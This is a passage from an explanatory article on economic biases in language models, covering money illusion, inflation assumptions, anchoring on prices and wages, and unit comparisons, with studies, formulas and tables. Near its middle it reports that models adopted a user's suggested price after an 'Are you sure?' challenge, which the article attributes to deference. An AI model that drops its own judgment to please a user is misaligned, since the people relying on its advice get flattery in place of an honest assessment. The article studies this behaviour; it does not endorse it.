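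For the publishers, by contrast, the models predicted more trouble at Ablex, where the nominal raises were lower. They named it as the firm with more morale problems in 60% of answers, compared with 49% of people's answers, and also predicted that its less favoured editors were more likely to leave. This may be compatible with their answer about Barbara. Her real raise is clearly smaller than Ann's, while the real raises at the two publishers are nearly equal. A model that predicted workers would act on real pay, and consider nominal pay only when real pay was about equal, would answer both questions as most of the models did. That would not explain why the models were divided over who is happier.

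Nobody observed whether real workers in Ann's or Barbara's position quit, so these predictions are untested, and the human respondents were guessing about other people too. If workers judge their pay in nominal terms, as the Canadian telephone survey suggests, and change jobs accordingly, the models were wrong about who would leave because they did not expect workers to have money illusion. An employer who asked a model which of the two women was more likely to quit would then have got bad advice, even though the answer looks unbiased.

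### Six models, sixty answers

The study reports only totals for all six models together, which matters most where the answers were divided. The 20 answers against buying the armchair could have come from two models giving that answer every time, or from all six giving it about a third of the time. In the first case, two models failed the test and four passed, while in the second, every model was unreliable. Someone choosing a model for financial advice would want to know which case it is.

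The study also reports the variance of the answers, but this does not distinguish the two cases, because the variance for a question with two possible answers follows directly from the percentages.

Although the answers are pooled, neither result can have come from only one or two models. Each model gave at most ten answers, so the 46 answers for Tom and the 49 in which Barbara leaves must each have come from at least five models.

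Pooling also makes the results look more precise than they are. Ciganovic and colleagues ran statistical tests that treat the 60 answers as independent, although ten answers from one model are likely to resemble each other. A standard formula shows how much this reduces the amount of information:

effective number of answers = 60 / (1 + 9r)

Here r is the correlation between answers from the same model. If r is 0, the 60 answers are independent. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 11 independent answers, and if r is 1, meaning each model always repeats itself, they are equivalent to only 6. Under the nominal frame, 60% of answers were for the indexed contract, and the margin of error on that figure is about 12, 29 or 39 points, respectively. The larger margins apply to conclusions about language models in general. Even 6 independent answers may be an overcount, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.1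 come from the same company and probably have much in common. For conclusions about these six models alone, repeating the question ten times is quite informative.

Most of the tests compare the answers with an even split between the options. This can show that the models did not answer at random, but not whether they were biased. The happiness answers, for example, were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses, which could mean that each model was unsure or that three models firmly disagreed with the other three. Mees and Franses used a more suitable standard for Beijing, comparing the answers with those they would expect from people who have no money illusion but are sometimes careless.

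Another concern is contamination, which occurs when a test question or its published answer appears in a model's training data. Some of the models' answers identified a scenario as an example of money illusion, and a few referred to the 1997 study, which has been in print for almost three decades. At least one public collection of psychology questions contains the full house problem and the rule that anyone who ranks Carl first counts as biased. A model trained on that collection could rank the three sellers correctly without adjusting any price.

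The study does not report how many answers mentioned the survey, or for which problems, so we cannot tell how much of the 98% for the house sales reflects memory. Changing the names, amounts and dates, as Mees and Franses did for Beijing, would have given some indication.

Contamination cannot explain all the results, however. A model that had memorized the study's discussion of the booksellers would have been expected to avoid choosing Tom, which the study describes as the typical mistake, yet most of the answers were for Tom. A model that copied the published human answers would have said that Ann was more likely to leave. Contamination could also lower a model's score, because a text about the survey contains people's mistaken answers as well as the correct ones. The high scores on the two raises and the houses are the least secure, because the memorized answer and the correct one are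 the same for those questions.

The free chat interfaces show what an ordinary user would see, but companies often change the settings and hidden instructions behind them, which makes the study hard to repeat exactly. All the questions were also hypothetical, so the results concern the judgments an agent might act on, not its actions.

### Newer models

All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer versions. Research on other biases suggests that whether the newer versions do better depends on the kind of question.

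Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to several generations of older models. They separated questions about beliefs, such as how to update an estimate after new evidence, from questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take. Newer and larger models answered the belief questions more rationally, but they answered the preference questions less rationally and more like humans. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions correctly, while the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus gave it to four.

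None of this concerned inflation, and the money illusion survey does not divide neatly into preferences and beliefs. The contract problem is about preferences, the house problem requires a calculation, and the predictions about Ann and Barbara are beliefs without a known correct answer. If the pattern carried over, newer models would make fewer mistakes like the one about the booksellers, but their choice of contract might still depend on the wording.

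The closest evidence on models from 2026 is about shopping. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and several small open models, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, such as a chef's knife. A sentence or two of context before each choice suggested either a treat or a routine purchase. All 12 models chose the premium version more often when the context suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the context, and letting a model reason at length before answering sometimes made it more sensitive.

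Most of these contexts are not frames in the strict sense, because they give the model information about the buyer. Someone who wants to replace a worn-out knife "without overpaying" has asked for a low price, so choosing the cheaper knife is good service. One pair of contexts comes closer to testing how models treat money. The buyer pays with either a gift card or a checking account, and keeps whatever is left over in both cases. The price and the product stay the same, but the models chose the premium version 36% more often with the gift card. This is not a clear error, since money on a gift card can usually be spent only at certain shops and is therefore worth a little less than cash. The effect was also the weakest of the five that Sun and colleagues measured. The strongest came from a context in which the buyer had recently earned a small reward and felt that the purchase was a reasonable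 treat.

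## What models believe about inflation

Most questions in the money illusion survey state how much prices have risen, so they test only whether a model uses the inflation rate correctly. But people rarely mention the rate when they ask about a savings account or a pay offer. The model then has to look up the rate or assume one, and a wrong assumption can make its advice wrong even if its arithmetic is right.

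A one-year deposit that pays 5% earns the saver about 2.9% in real terms if inflation is 2% (1.05 / 1.02), but loses her about 2.8% if inflation is 8% (1.05 / 1.08). A model that learned mostly from text written when inflation was near 2% might recommend the deposit in a year when inflation is 8%, because it assumes the lower rate. This is a factual mistake rather than money illusion, since the model did compare real values. Telling the model the current rate should correct the mistake, whereas a model with money illusion would still lean towards the nominal figure.

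A model's price estimates can also be out of date. Suppose an agent's training data ended three years ago, when plumbers charged $400 for a certain repair. If prices have risen 3% a year since then, the repair now costs about $437. An agent that has the correct inflation rate but still treats $400 as the normal price would reject a fair quote. In a pay negotiation, it might accept a salary that was good three years ago but no longer is.

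Users often cannot tell how old a model's information is. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a method for estimating when a model's training data end, found that several models have more than one partial cut-off, possibly from different stages of training. Some models gave a cut-off date that was too early, yet made up events from long after their training. A model can also give outdated facts without warning, as in one example where a model used old thresholds in medical guidance and expressed no doubt about them.

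Models recall official statistics unevenly, even for years that their training data cover. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models recalled some recent figures precisely but older ones less accurately. The models also mixed up first estimates with later revisions, and one period's figures with those of earlier and later periods.

Other economic knowledge seems to go out of date more slowly. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), models predicted households' answers to economic surveys about as well for periods after their training cut-offs as for periods before. This may be because training data seldom contain individual households' answers.

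### A simulated survey of British households

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, studied what OpenAI's old model GPT-3.5-turbo assumes about inflation. They work at the Bank of England, which surveys British households every quarter about how fast they think prices are rising. The model's training data end in September 2021, just before inflation surged. British inflation had averaged 2.6% since 1989, but by February 2023 it was 9.2%.

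The researchers created a simulated respondent for each of about 3,800 people in the February 2023 survey. They told the model to pretend to be someone of that person's age, income, region, housing situation and social class. They then gave it recent inflation rates for food (17%), restaurants (9.8%), energy (88%) and everything else (5%), and asked how prices had changed over the past 12 months. The model had to pick a range, such as a rise of 13–14%. They shuffled the ranges for each respondent because the order of options can affect a model's choice.

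With these price signals, the model's average answer was 10.8%, compared with 8.6% for the real respondents. Without the signals, the average fell to 3.2%, close to the average of the training years. These figures come from the least random setting. In a much more random setting, the model's averages were 9.4% with the signals and 2.7% without.

An agent that assumed 3.2% inflation would have expected a deposit paying 5% interest to gain 1.7% in real terms. At the actual inflation rate of 9.2%, the deposit would have lost 3.8%.

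However, the prompt that Anesti and colleagues published contains no date, so without the price signals, nothing indicated that the model's information was old. The model was also answering as a survey respondent, so its answers may reflect what it predicted such a person would say rather than the inflation rate it would use to advise someone.

The price signals corrected the model's estimate of current inflation but made its long-term forecasts too high. The real respondents expected inflation to fall to 5.1% after one year and about 3.9% after five, while the model's forecasts averaged 6.3% and 5.4%. Inflation had fallen to 3.8% by February 2024. So a user who tells a model the current rate may still get poor advice about a multi-year deposit.

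Later GPT models had the opposite problem. When Anesti and colleagues gave them the survey without price signals, the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release, and it rose even among models with the same official cut-off of September 2021. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on human feedback gave the models newer information. Inflation fell quickly after its peak, so the later models risked overestimating it, which could discourage a saver from making a deposit that would gain in real terms.

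### Food, energy and everything else

Headline inflation, the rate for the whole basket of goods and services, is approximately a weighted average of the rates for its parts. The weight of each part is its share of household spending. Food had a weight of 0.096, restaurants 0.074, energy 0.041 and everything else 0.789. With the price signals from the prompt, this gives:

0.096 × 17 + 0.074 × 9.8 + 0.041 × 88 + 0.789 × 5 ≈ 9.9

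The official rate was 9.2%. The two figures differ partly because the signals are averages over the three months before the survey. Energy made up 4% of spending but contributed more than a third of the total because its price had nearly doubled.

Anesti and colleagues wanted to know whether the model combined the signals in a similar way. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are three price signals (food and restaurants together, energy, and everything else), and the winnings are the model's average answer. The calculation has four steps:

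1. Set all three signals to zero and record the model's average answer.
2. Switch the signals to their real values one at a time, and note how much the answer changes at each step.
3. Do this for all six possible orders of the three signals.
4. For each signal, average the changes it caused over the six orders.

The order matters because a signal's effect can depend on the others. Energy comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and between the other signals in two. Its Shapley value is therefore:

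1/3 × (change when energy comes first) + 1/6 × (change when it comes after food and restaurants only) + 1/6 × (change when it comes after everything else only) + 1/3 × (change when it comes last)

The table compares the results with each component's contribution to the weighted average above.

| Component | Share of spending | Points of headline inflation | Points of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
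| Food and restaurants | 17.0% | 2.36 | 6.18 |
| Energy | 4.1% | 3.61 | 2.79 |
| Everything else | 78.9% | 3.94 | 1.76 |
| Sum | 100% | 9.91 | 10.73 |

Anesti and colleagues print the last sum as 11.73, but the three values add up to 10.73, which also fits the average answer of 10.8%.

The model's total was roughly right because two errors nearly cancelled out. The model gave far too much weight to food and restaurants and far too little to everything else. If rents and other services had driven inflation while food prices stayed flat, the errors would have added up instead.

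People also pay too much attention to food prices, probably because they buy food so often. In British survey data from 2002 to 2021, perceived inflation rose by about 0.3 points for each additional point of inflation in food and restaurants, nearly twice those categories' share of spending. The model's answer rose by 0.68 points, four times their share. This suggests the model exaggerated a human bias, possibly because it was imitating people. The comparison is rough, since the human figure comes from a regression on past surveys and the model's figure comes from changing one number in a prompt.

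Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a consistent account of consumer inflation. If inflation in every component rises by one point, headline inflation must also rise by one point. But when they varied one signal at a time, the model's responses to a one-point change were 0.68 for food and restaurants, 0.15 for energy and 0.77 for everything else, which add up to 1.6.

Its answers also hardly changed when inflation in everything else moved between 0% and 2%. That inflation averaged 1.7% before the surge, so in a normal year, price changes in almost four fifths of household spending would have had little effect on the model's answers. When food inflation was very high, further increases did not consistently raise the answer, possibly because the highest answer option was "more than 15%".

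### Forecasts made before the figures came out

A deposit's real return depends on future inflation, so an agent also needs to forecast it. Asking a model to "forecast" past inflation is a poor test of this skill. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that models can recall exact economic figures from before their training cut-off, even when told to ignore data from after the supposed forecast date.

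In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to assume it was May 2021 and forecast US inflation for May 2022. In 17.5% of its answers, it forecast 8.6%, although inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual rate was 8.5%.

In a fair test, the same model made new forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, without internet access. Its forecasts for the coming year barely changed from month to month, regardless of inflation. For the current month, its mean squared error was about seven times that of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimate. It got the direction of the monthly change wrong 54% of the time, compared with 15% for the Cleveland Fed.

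The errors were small in absolute terms. A mean squared error of 0.080 corresponds to a typical error of just under 0.3 percentage points, which would rarely change a decision about a deposit. But inflation was fairly stable during those months. A forecast that hardly moves does much more damage when inflation jumps, as it did in Britain in 2022.

Alam and colleagues also added the top ten web search results to the prompt. The forecasts then moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

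### Do search and live data solve the problem?

In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave web search to OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The models estimated 16 US economic indicators for November 2025 to March 2026, updating their estimates every hour until the official figures came out. Because the figures were still unpublished, the models could not recall them from training or look them up.

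Inflation in March 2026 was hard to forecast because gasoline prices rose 21.2% within the month, which pushed annual inflation up to 3.3%. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was only 2.6%. The table shows each model's typical estimate in the week before the figure came out on April 10, along with the model's last estimate.

| Model | Median estimate, April 2–7 | Last estimate | Error of last estimate, in points |
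|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

Qwen3-80B, the smaller Qwen model, kept its estimate between 2.6% and 2.7% throughout, even though it had the same web access as the other models. Zhao and colleagues think it was following the core rate. They did not record the models' searches, so they cannot say whether Qwen3-80B missed the news about gasoline or gave it too little weight. GPT-3.5-turbo made the opposite mistake and reacted too strongly to food and energy prices.

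GPT-5's perfect last estimate makes it look more reliable than it was. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a $1 bet every hour on the range that contained a model's current estimate. For March, the winning range was 2.8% or higher. GPT-5 lost $86.50 on 128 bets, and because winning bets paid almost no profit, its estimate must have been too low about two-thirds of the time. The Cleveland Fed's estimate, which uses daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices, was in the right range for all 128 bets.

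Sticking to one estimate sometimes helped. Over February and March, Qwen3-80B's bets on inflation earned 11%, more than any of the other three models' bets, because it had done well in February. Qwen3-235B raised its February estimate in response to an oil shock that came too late to affect that month. GPT-5 lost 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 72%, while betting on the Cleveland Fed's estimates would have earned 92%.

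The models did better when Zhao and colleagues combined all 16 indicators. The study's main score measures how well a model's departures from the consensus of professional forecasters would have predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of zero means the model did as well as the consensus. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three scored between −0.028 and −0.122. Consumer price inflation accounted for about half of the models' average shortfall. Professionals are hard to beat on this indicator, as their consensus was within 0.1 points of the official rate in four of the five months.

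Search mostly solves the problem for past inflation. Zhao and colleagues kept GPT-5 running for five days after three of the releases, including the March inflation figure, and its estimates moved to the official values within a day. An agent checking whether last year's raise kept up with prices can therefore find the answer if it searches instead of relying on memory.

Search helps less with future inflation, but a moderate forecasting error is less harmful than an outdated assumption. If an agent expects 2.7% inflation and it turns out to be 3.3%, the real return on a 5% deposit is 1.6% instead of 2.2%, so the saver still gains purchasing power. For the current month, an agent would probably do best to use the Cleveland Fed's estimate, which is free and public, instead of making its own.

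More elaborate tools had mixed results. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same releases. The plain version with web search scored −0.080. Adding a financial analysis plug-in, without the paid data that some of its functions require, changed the score to −0.055, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the three inflation indicators, the plug-in version correctly predicted whether a figure would be above or below the consensus 43% of the time, compared with 71% for the plain version.

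In the third version, one agent researched each figure, a second checked it independently, and a third reconciled their estimates. It scored 0.020, the only positive result of the three, but its lead over the plain version could be due to chance because the comparison covered only about a month of releases. Its estimates stayed much closer to the professional consensus, perhaps because averaging two independent estimates tends to moderate extreme ones. A run took about 15 minutes and an average of 173 web searches.

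## Anchoring on prices, wages and other numbers

An agent that knows the current inflation rate can still misjudge an amount because an irrelevant number in its prompt shifts its estimate, an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

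### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a simple measure of this effect in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of buyers writes down 90 and another writes down 10, and each buyer then makes an offer for the same used bicycle. If the median offers are $62 and $46, the index is 16 / 80, or 0.2. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel of fortune was 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

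When the anchors are far apart, the index can be small even if the effect is costly, so it helps to know the shift in dollars as well. If the high anchor had been 9,000 and the offers had stayed the same, the index would have been about 0.002, but the buyers would still have offered $16 more.

### When an old price is useful

A number is evidence about a value if the number would probably have been different had the value been different. An old price or salary usually meets this condition once adjusted for inflation, but a number spun on a wheel of fortune does not.

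Suppose a woman earned $50,000 last year and prices have risen 6% since then. Her old salary is evidence of what her employer was willing to pay for her work, and it is worth $53,000 in today's money. An agent negotiating her pay that starts from $50,000 and adjusts for only half the inflation will ask for $51,500. That looks like a 3% raise but cuts her real pay by 2.8%. Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to such insufficient adjustment, so anchoring on an old nominal amount may be one cause of money illusion.

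An old price loses its value as evidence when better information is available. Suppose a couple paid $300,000 for a house ten years ago, and three nearly identical houses on the same street have just sold for $420,000 each. The couple's purchase price now adds almost nothing to an estimate of what their house would fetch. If an agent recommends a lower asking price to them than to neighbours who paid $380,000, it is anchoring. A test for this changes the old price and keeps the current information the same.

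Many anchors are partly informative. The seller of a house may know things about it that a valuer does not, so the asking price carries some information, even though the seller also wants a high price. *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor* (Soatto, 2022) reviews earlier research in which professional estate agents' valuations followed the asking price, even though the agents took pride in ignoring it. When two independent estimates are equally reliable, the best guess lies halfway between them. An anchoring index of 0.5 could therefore be ideal if the number came from a second expert, but it is a clear error if the number came from a wheel of fortune.

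### A stated minimum wage

Soatto ran one of the first experiments on anchoring in a language model. He asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and people in the United States what wage would be fair for a materials worker. Some prompts contained only a job description, while others added that there was no minimum wage, or that it was $5, $7.50, $10, $15, $20, $50 or $100 an hour.

Stating a realistic minimum wage moved the average answer towards that wage, for both people and GPT-3. When the stated minimum was $50 or $100, the answers split into two groups. Most people named a wage close to the minimum, while the rest gave answers close to, but somewhat above, those of people who had read only the job description. GPT-3's answers split the same way, but most were in the lower group. The average falls between the two groups, so it doesn't show this split.

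GPT-3 also suggested wages that averaged $5.32 less than people did. Soatto suspects that this is because its training data were out of date. If so, an agent that expects a plumber to charge the price of three years ago has the same problem.

However, a minimum wage is evidence about fair pay as well as an anchor. Employers may not pay less than the minimum, and a place where it is $100 probably has very high prices, so someone who raises their idea of a fair wage after reading that figure may be making a sensible inference. Soatto also tried the question about African countries, where the number in the prompt is irrelevant. GPT-3's most likely answer was 9% after an anchor of 10% and 54% after an anchor of 65%.

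### Measuring the whole output distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can measure anchoring without collecting any answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025) did this in *Anchors in the Machine* with six small open models that are now old.

The prompts imitated the wheel-of-fortune experiment. In one, the model reads that a wheel displayed 10, is asked whether the percentage of South American countries in the UN is more or less than 10, and is then asked to estimate it. There were five such questions, each with the anchors 10 and 65 and a second pair also 55 points apart, such as 20 and 75. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the totals because the models might have seen it in training.

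The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the probability that the model assigns to each answer from 0% to 100%.
2. Rescale these 101 probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply each answer by its probability and add the results, which gives the expected answer.
4. Subtract the expected answer after the low anchor from the expected answer after the high one.

On the question about South America, Google's Gemma-2B had an expected answer of 23.4% after an anchor of 10 and 52.1% after an anchor of 65. Dividing this 28.7-point shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.52, using expected answers instead of medians.

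The higher anchor raised the expected answer in 58 of 60 comparisons. The table shows each model's average over its ten comparisons, calculated from Valencia-Clavijo's detailed results. It also includes the study's own sensitivity score.

| Model | Average shift, in points | Smallest and largest shift | Average index | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 | 9.83 |
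| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 | 5.89 |

Three of the models had an index close to the human 0.36. For the anchors 10 and 65, Valencia-Clavijo reports a typical shift of 7.2 points, compared with 20 for people. But the 7.2 comes from taking each model's median over five different questions before comparing the anchors. Comparing the anchors on each question and then averaging gives a shift of 13 points for the median model. Neither comparison with people is exact, because the human figure comes from a question that the model figures leave out.

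Llama-2-7B's results show why such experiments also need a condition without an anchor. After the high anchor, its expected answer was within 4 points of the anchor in nine of ten cases. After the low anchor, its expected answers ranged from 18% to 78%. When the low-anchor answer was high, the shift between the two answers was small, even though the model followed the high anchor closely.

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to attribute the shift to the anchor using Banzhaf values, which are related to the Shapley values that Anesti and colleagues used for inflation. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor. There are eight ways to include or omit the first three. For each, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how much adding the anchor changed an answer's log probability. The anchor's Banzhaf value is the plain average of these eight changes,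 whereas a Shapley value would give some of them more weight than others. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged the Banzhaf values over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one.

For Gemma-2B and South America, the high anchor's contribution was 11.5 times the low anchor's. For GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor's contribution was usually smaller than the low anchor's, even though the model's estimates went up. The sensitivity score combines the anchors' attributed contributions with the shift in the expected answer, so Phi-2 ranks second even though its expected answer shifted the least.

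The plain shift is more useful than this attribution score for judging how strongly a number influences a model's estimate. The score gives all 101 answers equal weight, so it measures whether the anchor made percentages in general more likely. An anchor could make nearby answers much more likely without producing a high score. The score is also unnecessary for identifying the cause. The two prompts differ only in the anchor, so the anchor must have caused the shift in every model, including GPT-Neo-125M.

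### What models would pay

Wadi and Fredette (2025), in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested anchoring on prices by adapting a 2003 experiment in which people considered paying a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. They gave each of 16 models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic a number ending in 15 or 95, then asked whether it would buy a product for that many dollars, and then the most it would pay. The six products, including coffee pods and a docking station, had an average list price of $53.

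On average, the models would pay $46 without an anchor, $31 after the low anchor and $78 after the high one. This gives an index of 0.59, based on averages instead of medians. Part of the effect may be consistency, because a model that has just agreed to buy coffee pods for $95 would contradict itself if it then gave $50 as the most it would pay.

The correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.70 for the average model and 0.39 in the human experiment, so Wadi and Fredette conclude that models are more susceptible than people. But a correlation measures how predictable the effect is, not how large it is. A model that always offered $30 after the low anchor and $31 after the high one would have a correlation of 1 and an index of about 0.01. People also differ in income and taste, which lowers their correlation, while repeated answers from one model tend to be similar.

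Random variation can also hide anchoring. GPT-4.1 nano had a correlation of about zero, but some of its prices were so extreme that an effect of the anchor would have been hard to see. Llama 2 70B also had a correlation near zero but gave no such extreme prices, so the anchor does seem to have had no effect on its prices. The newer Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.99.

Wadi and Fredette also report that newer models price products less accurately on average, but their averages include answers given after an anchor. Llama 3 70B missed the list price by an average of $33, compared with $18 for Llama 2 70B. Without an anchor, Llama 2 70B was less accurate than the newer models of similar size. The newer models seem to have better information about prices, but the number in the prompt also seems to influence their answers more.

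### Suggestions from an intern or a consultant

In ordinary use, the number in a prompt often comes from a person who can claim some relevant knowledge. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, had two models recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt. The prompt stated the unit cost ($12), the target margin and competitors' prices. When the prompt included no suggested price, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended $63.71 on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97. Other prompts added one sentence with a suggested price, attributed to sources ranging from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey.

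The table shows how far these suggestions moved each model, averaged over seven sources. Dividing the change by the distance from the model's usual price to the suggestion gives a single-anchor version of the index. The moderate suggestions differ between models because Cohen and Hage-Youssef scaled them to each model's usual price.

| Suggestion to Haiku 4.5 | Change | Share of distance | Suggestion to GPT-5.4 Mini | Change | Share of distance |
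|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 2% | $10 | −$5.26 | 11% |
| $30 | −$4.35 | 13% | $26 | −$8.30 | 27% |
| $52 | −$5.38 | 46% | $47 | −$4.51 | 45% |
| $78 | +$6.41 | 45% | $70 | +$11.42 | 88% |
| $100 | +$5.40 | 15% | $90 | +$17.76 | 54% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 5% | $160 | +$12.74 | 12% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0.1% | $1,000 | +$5.55 | 0.6% |

Both models gave plausible suggestions much more weight than absurd ones, as a good adviser would. Haiku 4.5's response also depended on the source. A suggestion of $52 lowered its price by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey and by $2.66 if it came from an intern. We can't say how much weight would have been right, since the experiment has no correct price.

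GPT-5.4 Mini's behaviour is harder to defend. A suggestion of $70 raised its price by about $11, whether the source was McKinsey or an intern. Even the suggestion to charge $1,000 for a T-shirt raised its price by more than $5, and the effect was larger when the source was the intern. The $1,000 figure is no evidence of the shirt's value, so this is anchoring in the strict sense.

The models adopted the suggested price more often when it came after their own recommendation, with the question "Are you sure?" Haiku 4.5 recommended exactly $78 in 97.5% of conversations after one such challenge, compared with 14.8% when the suggestion was in the first prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended exactly $70 in 32.1% and 7.0% of conversations, respectively. The suggested prices and sources were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from deference to the user rather than anchoring.

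### Tests on recent models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separated anchoring from the use of evidence by varying the stated source of a number. Models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number either to a random number generator, which made it an anchor, or to a reliable source, which made it evidence.

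Because the answers ranged from small to very large quantities, Jhang used logarithms:

log index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The high anchor is always 2.25 times the low one, so an index of 1 means that the estimate made with the high anchor is 2.25 times the estimate made with the low one.

When the anchors were random numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and the effect on Sonnet 5.5 was not statistically reliable. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, so its estimates after the high and low anchors differed by about 3%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, so its estimates after the high anchor were more than twice those after the low one.

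These results may understate how much strong models anchor on prices and wages. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol could recall so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for it, and a model that recalls an answer doesn't need to estimate it. Models can't recall what a particular used sofa is worth or what a T-shirt should cost, so they have to estimate. Confidence also seems to matter more than accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's (2026) finding that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, while unsure models remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

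Models show more anchoring on questions of judgment. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, managerial decisions to answer on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring shifted all seven models' answers in the same direction as people's. The average shift was 16% of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an 11-option scale. The test included only five anchoring scenarios, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other situations.

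Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment. By contrast, Jhang reports that *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which simulates price negotiations between models, found less anchoring in reasoning models. A seller's opening price is a harder case than a random number because the buyer can learn from it even though the seller chose it to influence the buyer.

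### Prices ending in 99

Shoppers also respond to the digits of the price itself. Demand often drops sharply when a price reaches a whole dollar, such as when it rises from $4.99 to $5.00. Economists call this left-digit bias. *Left-Digit Bias* (Patel, 2026) cites a study of ride-sharing in which about half of the fall in demand from higher prices occurred at whole-dollar amounts. No one appears to have tested directly whether language models are sensitive to prices ending in 99.

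The usual explanation is that people perceive $4.99 as lower than it is. Patel proposes instead that some shoppers perceive prices correctly but consider a product only if it costs less than some whole-dollar limit. A shopper with a limit of $5 would then pass up a $5 product even if it was worth $5.40 to her.

A test on shopping agents would have to account for such limits. If a user tells an agent to spend less than $5, the agent should buy at $4.99 and refuse at $5.00, so its purchases will show the same sudden drop even if it has no bias.

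## Units and currencies

A seller can also change the digits of a price by changing its unit. A price of $4.99 is the same as 499 cents or, at 13 US cents to the Hong Kong dollar, about 38 Hong Kong dollars. To compare amounts in different units, a buyer has to combine each number with the size of its unit. The most detailed study of how language models do this is about lengths and weights rather than money.

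### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave models thousands of questions like this one. The number 110 is larger than 1.2, but 1.2 m is the greater length. Logarithms to base 10 separate the contribution of the numbers from that of the units:

numeral difference = log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96

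unit difference = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2

margin = numeral difference + unit difference ≈ −0.04

Here 0.01 and 1 are the lengths of a centimetre and a metre in metres. The margin is positive when the first quantity is larger, negative when the second is larger, and closer to zero the closer the two quantities are. For example, comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m gives a margin of −0.04, which means that 110 cm is about 8% shorter.

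The study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Five of the seven are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other two were also trained to follow instructions. The models had to name the larger quantity without writing out any reasoning first.

All seven models became less accurate as the quantities got closer together. The table shows results from one test of 5,000 comparisons, in which guessing would have been right half the time.

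| Size of the margin | Larger quantity divided by smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
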